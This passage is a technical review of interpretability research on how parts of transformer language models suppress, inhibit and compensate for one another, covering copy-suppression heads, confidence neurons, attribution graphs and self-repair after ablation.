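Splitting the matrices revealed the connections. One piece of inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with name mover 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one or two dominant pieces. Deleting the top piece from a single inhibition head generally weakened the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%, although head 7.3 was an exception.

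Merullo and colleagues then replaced an inhibition head's output with different multiples of one piece's output direction. Scaling it one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second. The effect didn't depend on which name was correct, which agrees with the position signal that Wang and colleagues had inferred from patching. Because the two studies found the same control signal with different methods, it is one of the better-supported examples of one part of a language model acting on another.

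The method worked less well for cases where one head affects another's keys, where the researchers found no comparable low-dimensional channel. They also began with pairs of heads already known to interact. Weights show only that a signal could pass between two parts, and whether it does depends on the text.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, extend the idea to ten models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They treat a head as a set of channels. Information passes between two words only if their states line up with a matching pair of the head's attention directions and the content lines up with a direction that the head copies. They use this to study how vague words such as "he" take on meaning from specific ones such as "Newton". The same description could apply to inhibition, but they did not set out to test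 that.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers also trace connections between features instead of whole heads or neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to every later MLP output. For a given prompt, they then hold the model's attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

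edge weight from *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*).

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total passes a threshold. A positive edge raises its target's input and a negative edge lowers it. When an 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", its basketball features had positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

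A negative edge may mean that one feature suppresses another, but the edge describes the replacement model, so the suppression needs to be tested in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with the effect of ablating the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but predicted effects many layers later much less accurately.

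One weakness of the graphs for finding controllers is that by default they include only active features, so a feature that another part has completely shut off does not appear. To find it, a researcher has to compare the prompt with a similar one on which the feature is active.

The other weakness comes from holding attention fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended there. A graph of the sentence about Mary and John would likewise trace "Mary" to the output but leave out the inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries, which is the control relation in that circuit.

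Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to fill this gap. A head's attention score is a product of the state at the current position and the state at an earlier one. Each state is approximately a sum of features, so the product expands into one term for every pair:

attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *aᵢ* *bⱼ* (**f**ᵢᵀ **W** **f**ⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

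Here *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the activations of features at the current and earlier positions, **f**ᵢ and **f**ⱼ are their directions, and **W** combines the head's query and key matrices. A positive term increases attention to the earlier position and a negative term reduces it. The researchers also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head to identify which attention scores to examine.

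For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features in those heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they held the attention of all other heads fixed. They suspect that the other heads otherwise compensate for the intervention.

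The method still does not fully explain where a head attends. Earlier positions compete for attention, so a head may attend to one word because something has lowered the score of another. The results include the negative terms that lower scores, but Kamath and colleagues must look for the important ones by hand.

### Ranking what a feature promotes or suppresses

An attribution graph covers one prompt. For a more general picture, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary method, published in May, that ranks the later features a given feature promotes or suppresses across many texts. The basic quantity is the overlap between what feature *i* writes and what feature *j* reads, *V*ᵢⱼ. With millions of features, many pairs overlap by accident and are never active together. The ranking therefore weights the overlap by how often and how strongly the two are active at once:

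ranking score = *V*ᵢⱼ × E[*aᵢ* *aⱼ*] / E[*aⱼ*],

where *a* is a feature's activation and E is the average over texts.

The researchers give the example of two features that both respond to "green" and promote green-related words. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed its answer from green to red, but inhibiting the second did not. This is because, according to the rankings, the first feature fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second fed into features for colour codes on web pages. Inhibiting the second feature did change the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

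They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the later features improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes as well improved it to 0.355. The extra information helped a little, but even the best score was closer to guessing than to perfect.

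The formula also misses any feature that suppresses another completely. If one feature always shuts another off, the two are never active together, so E[*aᵢ* *aⱼ*] and the score are both zero, however strongly negative the connection. The formula can still rank features that another feature only weakens. Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that this measure handles inhibition badly.

### Finding a signal does not mean being able to control it

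*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) argues that the parts that can produce a behaviour need not be the parts whose removal disables it. Researchers often assume otherwise, taking a successful edit as proof that they have found the right place and expecting an edit to work once they have found it. Backups may preserve the behaviour after the parts that can produce it are removed. Removing other parts may stop the behaviour only by damaging parts that other tasks share. Several existing search methods found sets of parts whose removal strongly affected the target behaviour but which scored below zero on a measure of whether the effect was specific to it.

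*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) tested the assumption on one kind of mistake in five open models. The models calculated determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrated by parts, and sometimes wrote one wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct working. At the position just before the sign, the researchers measured how strongly each layer favoured the sign the model then wrote. Depending on the model and task, this preference peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70 to 100% of the errors.

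They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the late layers that contributed most to the sign. This flipped between 4% and 93% of the signs in new cases where the model had wrongly written a minus. Phi-4 had the lowest figures, although 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integral errors had peaked late. The researchers had predicted this before scoring the new cases, and 23 of their 29 recorded predictions held. A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 sign in 923, so the successes in other models were not due to general disturbance.

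Phi-4 appears to resist the edit because it writes the sign many times over, across about 15 layers, and by a wide margin. Its preferred sign typically led by 17.8 logits on determinants, and replacing the outputs of its top 15 contributing layers with averages reduced the lead by only 1.34. "Localised" in the paper's title therefore means late in the network, not confined to a few parts. The study shows that a signal's depth is not enough to predict whether an edit will work, but it provides less evidence about signals that come from one or two identifiable components.

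Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that layers which always push towards minus are easier to override than layers which amplify whichever sign is ahead. Their results fit this poorly, since Llama-3.3-70B's main layer was a clear amplifier, yet the subtraction flipped 21 of the model's 26 minus errors on integrals. The number of layers involved and the size of the lead seem to explain Phi-4 better.

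On determinants, where the edit did fix mistakes, subtracting the direction also changed 131 of the 138 minus signs that Llama had written correctly, and none of its 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore controls whether the model writes a minus sign and carries no information about whether that sign is correct.

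## Parts that suppress what other parts propose

When Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small correctly chooses "Mary" over the repeated "John", they found two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attended to "Mary" as the name movers did but lowered its logit instead of raising it. They called these heads negative name movers. The heads didn't lower the logit enough to change the model's answer.

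Olsson and colleagues had described similar heads in larger models. When a sequence of tokens repeats, these heads find the earlier occurrence and lower the logit of the token that followed it. Each of these heads might suppress tokens only for a specific task, or they might all apply one general rule that researchers had only observed in narrow tasks.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue for a general rule. They studied head 10.7, usually written L10H7, on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They describe its main role in three steps:

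1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they raise the logit of "love".
2. At "and", the head's query reflects this prediction. It matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations such as "war" more probable.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head makes "Mary" less likely. It does this whether or not the copied token is correct. This still helps on average, because models often assign too much probability to repeating a recent word. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the head makes a second "Adobe" less likely, and the correct next word is "passwords".

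The researchers checked the third step using the model's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to that token alone. In 84.7% of cases, the token was among the ten, out of about 50,000, whose logits fell most. In real text, the same was true in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

For the second step, they calculated how strongly a prediction of each token would draw the head's attention to each possible earlier token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the prediction drew the most attention to the same token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, so the head might have been matching any similar vectors. To check this, the researchers repeated the calculation with each token's input representation in place of the prediction, and the match was much weaker.

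They also sampled completions from the 5% on which the head had the greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose scores it lowered most.

### What the 76.9% figure measures

To estimate how much of the head's effect this account explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. First, they reduced what the head copies from each earlier token to the part that lowers that token's logit. Second, they kept only the contributions of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.

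They then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that equals zero when the two are identical. As a baseline, they replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the output with its average. The share of the effect explained is

1 − (average divergence with the reduced head) / (average divergence with the head's contribution averaged out).

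This came to 76.9%. The reduced head therefore changed the output about 23% as much as averaging out the head did. The first cut, which restricts what the head writes, gave 81.1% on its own, and the second gave 95.2%, so most of the loss came from the first. On the 1% of completions where the head mattered most, the figure for the reduced head was 88.1%.

The 76.9% figure is a share of a distance between probability distributions, averaged over ordinary text, so it doesn't mean that the head suppresses copying 76.9% of the time. It covers only the head's direct effect on the output, although this accounts for most of the head's effect on the model's accuracy.

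The test shows that attention to predicted tokens accounts for most of the head's effect. It does not show that the prediction fully determines where the head attends, because the reduced head kept the real head's attention weights. When the researchers restricted the head's queries to the output directions of predicted tokens, they recovered less of the effect. They say they cannot explain exactly when the head suppresses copying or how strongly.

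The evidence from other models is more limited. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that best fit the attention test were among the three most negative heads on the indirect object task. Pythia models showed weaker copy suppression.

### Copying comes first in training

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why such heads form. The heads might reduce overconfidence, since a model gains little by pushing a probability from high to very high but loses a lot if the prediction is wrong. They might correct early heads that learn to copy too readily. Or they might cancel a tendency to repeat the current token, which is a side effect of using the same matrix for input and output. The third theory can't explain the heads in Pythia, which uses separate matrices. To test the second, the researchers suggest checking partly trained models to see whether suppression appears together with copying.

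Dahiya and Blondin followed both processes through training in *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026). They tested checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on the indirect object task. Each model began near chance, then favoured the repeated name, and later chose the right one almost every time. The 160M model was least accurate after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, when it was right only 32% of the time. Its general ability to predict text improved throughout. Nine other training runs of the same model showed the same dip.

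Copying was one cause of the dip. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that hurt the right answer at the low point (21 of 144 in the 160M model). They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats, and the logit difference rose by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M and 0.38 in the 1B. When they changed only the name that these heads read at the first mention, the heads' support moved to the new name, which shows that the heads were copying whatever name they read.

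The researchers next identified, in each fully trained model, the head whose removal most weakened the model's preference for the right name, and traced that head back through training. The table gives the head's attention to the second mention of the repeated name and its effect on that name's logit. A negative effect means the head lowers the logit.

| Pythia model | Head | Attention at the low point | Attention at the end | Push at the low point | Push at the end |
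|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 8.9 | 0.009 | 0.934 | −0.03 | −6.22 |
| 410M | 12.12 | 0.062 | 0.336 | −0.005 | −2.10 |
| 1B | 11.0 | 0.014 | 0.527 | −0.025 | −7.27 |

These heads did almost nothing when the models were most wrong. In the 160M model, the head's attention rose to 0.849 within the next 1,000 steps, but its push reached only −1.34, about a fifth of its final strength. The head evidently learned where to attend well before it learned to suppress at full strength.

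Dahiya and Blondin also copied the trained head's weights into the same head at the low point and left the rest of the early model unchanged. This closed 35% of the gap in logit difference between the early and final versions of the 160M model, 68% for the 410M and 41% for the 1B. The early models must already have been producing signals that the trained head could use. Other parts of the models also contribute to the recovery, since accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99% when the researchers removed the heads from the fully trained models.

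Copying developed before suppression in two separately trained GPT-2 models, although different heads did the suppressing in each. This fits the theory that suppression corrects early copying, but the order alone can't show that copying causes suppression to form. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could produce the same order, and that settling the question would require interfering with copying during training.

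Another difference is that the Pythia heads lower the wrong name, while the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the right one. A copy suppressor could do either, depending on which name earlier parts promote. The attention and push values fit that explanation, but they don't show that an earlier prediction triggers the Pythia heads.

### Neurons that lower confidence in every token

Head 10.7 lowers the logits of particular tokens. Some neurons in the last layer instead reduce the model's confidence in whatever it is about to predict. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons do this with almost no direct effect on any logit.

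The rescaling before the output matrix, part of an operation called layer normalisation or LayerNorm, divides the residual stream vector by σ, the standard deviation of its entries. Suppose a neuron adds a large vector *n* to the stream **x**, in a direction that the output matrix barely reads. For any token with output direction *u*, the product *u*·*n* is then close to zero, and

new logit = *u*·(**x** + *n*) / σ′ ≈ (σ / σ′) × old logit,

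where σ′ is the larger standard deviation after the addition. All logits shrink by the same factor. If the leading token is 4 logits ahead of the next, it is about 55 times as probable. Doubling σ halves the lead to 2 logits, and the leading token is then only about 7 times as probable. The ranking of the tokens stays the same.

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, about a dozen of which the output matrix maps to almost nothing. The confidence neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. To confirm that the neurons act through σ, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of six of them with averages, first letting σ change and then holding it at its original value. Holding σ fixed removed much of the effect, and for some neurons nearly all of it. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding σ fixed made no significant difference. The researchers found confidence neurons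 in several model families, in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, acts as a hedge. It slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the penalty when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is visible on repeated text, where the model becomes very sure of the next token once it has found the repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice and, during the repeat, kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average. The entropy of the output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70%. The neuron's activation also dropped when they disabled an attention head that detects repetition. The neuron therefore has a fairly specific trigger, although it doesn't target any particular token.

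In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a more drastic test of whether confidence neurons work by changing σ, the standard deviation LayerNorm divides each vector by. They replaced σ with a fixed number in stages while fine-tuning GPT-2 models. The models predicted text nearly as well as before. If confidence neurons work by changing σ, they should have no effect in these models.

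That is what happened in GPT-2 Medium. Replacing the activation of any one of its top three confidence neurons with its average worsened the original model's predictions but made no difference in a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. In a control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm, the neurons still had an effect, though a weaker one than in the original.

The altered models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the confidence neurons explains all of the change, because other components also had to cope with inputs that varied more in size. How much the model's calibration depends on these neurons is therefore less certain than how they work, for which the experiment is strong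 evidence.

Direct logit attribution treats σ as fixed, so it misses these neurons. It can also be inaccurate for other parts. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates with the exact direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small, and the average error was 49% of the average effect.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons that, unlike the first, change individual logits. They raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens.

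### How much opposition does a losing token meet?

The strongest case against targeted suppression is Oskin's comparison of a token that a model nearly chose with other tokens. Oskin used a hundred pairs of positions in each of six models. The two positions in a pair share their last four tokens, but the model confidently predicts a different token at each. The token that wins at one position therefore loses at the other, probably because of something earlier in the text.

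At the position where the token lost, Oskin measured how much every neuron and attention channel added to its logit or subtracted from it. A channel is one of the numbers in an attention head's output, and each head in GPT-2 small has 64. Oskin then compared the opposition to the losing token with three floors:

- the opposition to another token from the model's top fifty
- the opposition to a token drawn at random from the vocabulary
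- the losing token's own contributions with their sizes kept and their signs shuffled, to show how concentrated the opposition would look by chance

The table's first three number columns show total opposition divided by total support. The last two show how much a token's logit rose when Oskin removed the eight components that had lowered it most.

| Model | Losing token | Top-fifty token | Random token | Rise for losing token | Rise for top-fifty token |
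|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's twelve-layer model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Relative to its support, the losing token received about as much opposition as another token that was only a candidate, and slightly less than a random token. The opposition was also no more concentrated than expected by chance. In GPT-2 small, 90% of the opposition came from 24% of all components, compared with 23% after shuffling the signs.

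Losing tokens lost because components gave the winning token more support, by a median of three to five logits, not because components suppressed the losing token. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token's total support still exceeded its total opposition.

Much of the opposition comes from a constant amount that each component adds regardless of the text. This constant accounts for about three quarters of the opposition in Oskin's own model, half in GPT-2 small and a quarter in Gemma and Qwen. Removing it did not change the conclusions.

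### Brakes in in-context learning

Gao and Gao (*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, November 2026) found a large suppressing effect in a different setting. They showed models a list of sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant descriptions and "bar" after complaints, and asked for the label of a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 "reader" heads find examples of the same kind and copy their labels. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, suppress the label that the model saw most recently.

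They measured the model's margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A gain of 1 nat multiplies the ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's by about 2.7. They ranked heads by removing them one at a time, then removed the top 24 together on fresh prompts.

| Model | All 24 brakes removed | 24 random heads removed | Largest effect of a single brake |
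|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +1.39 | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.90 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

Removing the suppressing heads nearly tripled Qwen's margin. An experimenter testing one head at a time could easily have missed them, especially in Llama, where 271 of the 288 heads tested changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats.

According to Gao and Gao, the brakes weaken the model's right answers because they correct a bias. The reader heads attend more to recent examples, so without the brakes the model favors whichever label came last. With the brakes, the order of the examples matters less, but the average margin is smaller. Copy suppression involves a similar trade-off, since head 10.7 corrects a general tendency to copy but also lowers right answers in some texts.

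Heads that hold back words' ordinary meanings also seem to help larger models follow examples that contradict those meanings. Gao and Gao tested four sizes of Qwen3 on examples that labelled animals "food" and foods "animal". As size rose from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the margin for following the examples rose from −0.03 to 1.05 nats, and the combined strength of these heads rose from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. This is a correlation across four sizes of one model family, so it doesn't show that the heads cause the change.

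Post-training appears to strengthen this suppression. Removing a group of mid-to-late heads raised the influence of word meaning by about 2 nats in the base version of Qwen3-4B and by 4.9 nats in the version trained to follow instructions. The suppression therefore already existed in the base model, as the fixed-wiring reading would predict.

It is not known what creates the brakes during training. Gao and Gao predicted that fine-tuning on prompts with many examples would strengthen them, because a bias towards recent examples does more harm in those prompts. The prediction failed. After 400 steps of this fine-tuning, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 nats after fine-tuning on prompts with few examples.

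### Do these results conflict?

These studies mostly measure different things. Oskin added up the opposition from every component, McDougall and colleagues examined what one head writes, and Gao and Gao measured how the gap between two labels changes when a group of heads is removed.

Differences between models can't explain the contrast between Oskin's result and copy suppression, because both studies included GPT-2 small. A difference in scale probably explains some of it, since head 10.7 supplies only 64 of the 46,080 components in Oskin's count, or about 0.14%. The head could strongly suppress one token and barely change a total that thousands of other components contribute to.

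Oskin's choice of comparison may explain more. Copy suppression acts on tokens that the model is predicting and that have already appeared in the text. The model promotes both the losing token and the top-fifty token, and Oskin did not separate tokens that had appeared earlier from those that had not. If the head opposed the two tokens about equally, the comparison would show no difference. A sharper test would compare how much head 10.7 lowers each of two tokens that the model promotes equally, only one of which is already in the text.

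Gao and Gao's measure has the opposite limitation. It is the change in the gap between two labels when the brakes are removed, so it shows that the brakes treat the labels unequally but not how much they oppose an unrelated word. If the brakes lowered every token's score by the same amount, the gap wouldn't change. The measure also includes effects through later components, which Oskin's count omits.

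Oskin describes the opposition to a token as a mirror of the support for it, not a signal about it. That seems right for most of the opposition in these models, but it is too broad for head 10.7, whose output singles out one token from the whole vocabulary. Oskin's evidence is stronger against the narrower idea that models contain a separate circuit for suppressing each word. Copy suppression doesn't need such circuits, because one head applies the same rule to almost every word and the text determines which word it suppresses.

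A rule like this can also be fixed wiring. A head that always responded in proportion to the strength of a prediction would still lower some tokens and not others, so targeted suppression is not evidence that the suppression switches on at a threshold. These studies do not show that head 10.7 or the brakes work that way.

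## Backup parts and self-repair after damage

When an experimenter deletes a part that supplies an answer, the answer's logit often falls by much less than the part had been adding, because later parts change their output and make up some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. A suppressor can cause it just by having less to suppress, and a backup can cause it by adding something it didn't add before. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found several separate causes. Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that most of what looks like self-repair has a single cause, which was already operating in the intact model.

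### The heads that replaced the name movers

Wang and colleagues found the first clear case in GPT-2 small, where removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the damaged model and picked out the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer. They called these heads backup name movers.

The eight heads had different roles in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, so they favoured neither. One copied the repeated name from its first mention, and another seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copied that name from its second mention.

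Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. A model trained with dropout does better in training if it can cope with missing parts.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and used resample ablation to remove whole layers one at a time.

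"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the drop in that logit when the layer is removed. The researchers expected the drop to be at least as large as the contribution, because removing a layer also disrupts later parts that use its output. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, and the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones.

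Late MLP layers also compensated for the deletions. They normally lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less after a layer promoting that answer was deleted. For deletions in the middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention contributed more when the deleted layer was early, and by layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

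The researchers illustrated the two responses with toy models that resemble the suppressor and the backup in the earlier worked example, except that the later part cancels or replaces the earlier part's whole signal. Deleting the earlier part therefore leaves the output of both models unchanged.

In the real model, compensation rose roughly in line with what the deleted layer had contributed. At layer 23, this relation accounted for 92% of the variation between prompts. Both toy models predict this relation, so it does not establish a fixed, proportional response. In both, the later part's contribution changes by the size of the lost signal, whether the part stops subtracting that amount or starts adding it. Comparing prompts therefore can't distinguish the two models, and an experimenter has to vary the strength of the signal on a single prompt.

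Self-repair doesn't require dropout, since it occurs in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, but those models also differ from GPT-2 in having separate input and output embedding matrices.

Self-repair is harder to explain in models trained without dropout, because a model in normal use never loses a layer, and spare parts kept only for that event would waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break parts of the network by accident, which would favor networks that still work when damaged. They called this "natural dropout".

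### What the suppressors account for

McDougall and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small to measure how much of its self-repair comes from copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a word that earlier parts predict. They removed the name movers and recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. A head's share of the self-repair is then

(its contribution after − its contribution before) / (the same change summed over all later heads).

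The two negative name movers accounted for 39%. They had been lowering the correct name's score, and they lowered it less once the name movers stopped predicting that name.

The name movers' output affects where later heads attend. When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backup heads attend to the name and copy it.

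The researchers also tested which part of the name movers' output the backup heads respond to. They passed on the change caused by removing the name movers, except for the component along the right name's output direction. Most backup heads contributed about as much as they did with the full change, so something else in the name movers' output must hold them back. The researchers did not identify it.

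### Several causes on ordinary text

All of these experiments used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on general text, mostly by resample ablation of single attention heads. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

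Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Some of the apparent repair came from LayerNorm, the rescaling that confidence neurons also work through. Let *S* be the number that the model divides the final vector by, and *S*′ its value after the deletion. If no later part changes its output,

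change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

Deleting a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so *S*/*S*′ is slightly above 1 and everything left in the vector is scaled up by that ratio. Suppose the old logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. An experimenter expecting a drop of 0.5 would record 0.19 of self-repair, even though no later component changed its output.

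For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. It exceeded 1 on 99% of those tokens with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Across many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as rough because the fractions are unstable and they had to cap them between 0 and 100%.

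Another cause of self-repair was that a few MLP neurons had been opposing a head's output and did so less after the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and the suppressor in the worked example at the start of the report behaves this way. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

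The researchers also offered a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer receives an approximate final prediction and reduces the remaining error. For example, several heads might be able to copy the name. The earliest one copies it and writes a signal that the copying is done, which stops the others from repeating it. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal disappears too, and a later head copies the name.

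Two findings about the backup name movers support this. They sometimes copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been deleted, and they start copying names when an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 Medium, Rushing and Nanda also found a head whose contribution falls in proportion to how much of its own output they add to its input.

The hypothesis does not cover every case. Heads that look up the previous token or an earlier repetition don't seem to be repaired after damage, and a circuit like the S-inhibition heads depends on particular parts acting in a particular order.

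Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They had first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but the LayerNorm result made them suspect that many cases are side effects of forcing a model into states that no text would produce.

### Deletion as an uncontrolled dose

Ahmad and colleagues reject that conclusion. They vary how much of an earlier part's signal remains instead of deleting it, and call this setting the dose, λ.

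The dial needs pairs of prompts. In their pairs, each prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, and the two statements differ only in the fact asserted. They first located the neurons that carry most of the answer, which they call the core. The core is one neuron in Llama-3-8B and two in each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Replacing the core's values with those from the other statement in the pair removed 53 to 57% of the margin by which each model preferred the right answer.

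Suppose a core neuron's activation is *a* on the prompt being tested and *a*′ on its partner. The midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. Setting the neuron to any value *v* gives it the dose

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint between them and carries no information about which statement the model read. Ahmad and colleagues treat the range from −1 to 1 as natural because its endpoints are the values the neuron takes on the two prompts.

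Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the tested prompt and 1 on the partner prompt, so *m* = 2 and Δ = −2. Suppose also that a later part contributes 0.5 − λ to the right answer.

| Value of the core neuron | Dose λ | Later part's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (normal) | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 (midpoint) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 (partner's value) | −1 | 1.5 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | Outside the natural range |

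Setting this neuron to zero reverses and exaggerates its signal, because zero lies beyond the partner's value. An experimenter who does this probably intends to remove the signal. If the experimenter tests the partner prompt instead, Δ changes sign and zero ablation gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the neuron normally carries on that prompt.

The other standard deletions don't give a constant dose either. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but not for each pair. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for the name movers in GPT-2 small, the dose from mean ablation fell outside the natural range in 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. With resampling from matched prompts, the replacement is about equally likely to come from the same kind of statement, which changes almost nothing, or from the opposite kind, which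 reverses the signal.

### Measuring one part inside an altered model

To measure what a later part contributes at each dose, Ahmad and colleagues use one intervention inside another.

1. They set the core to the chosen dose, run the tested prompt and record the margin in favour of the right answer.
2. They run the partner prompt with its core at the mirror-image dose, the same distance from the midpoint on the other side. They save the later part's activation.
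3. They run the tested prompt again with its core still at the chosen dose, and insert the saved activation into the later part.

The later part's contribution, *E*, is the amount by which the margin falls between the first step and the third. *E* is positive if the part was supporting the right answer and negative if it was opposing it. The core has the same dose in both runs, so its own effect on the margin cancels out. Unlike direct logit attribution, *E* also includes the part's effects through components after it.

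Inside the natural range, they find that

*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

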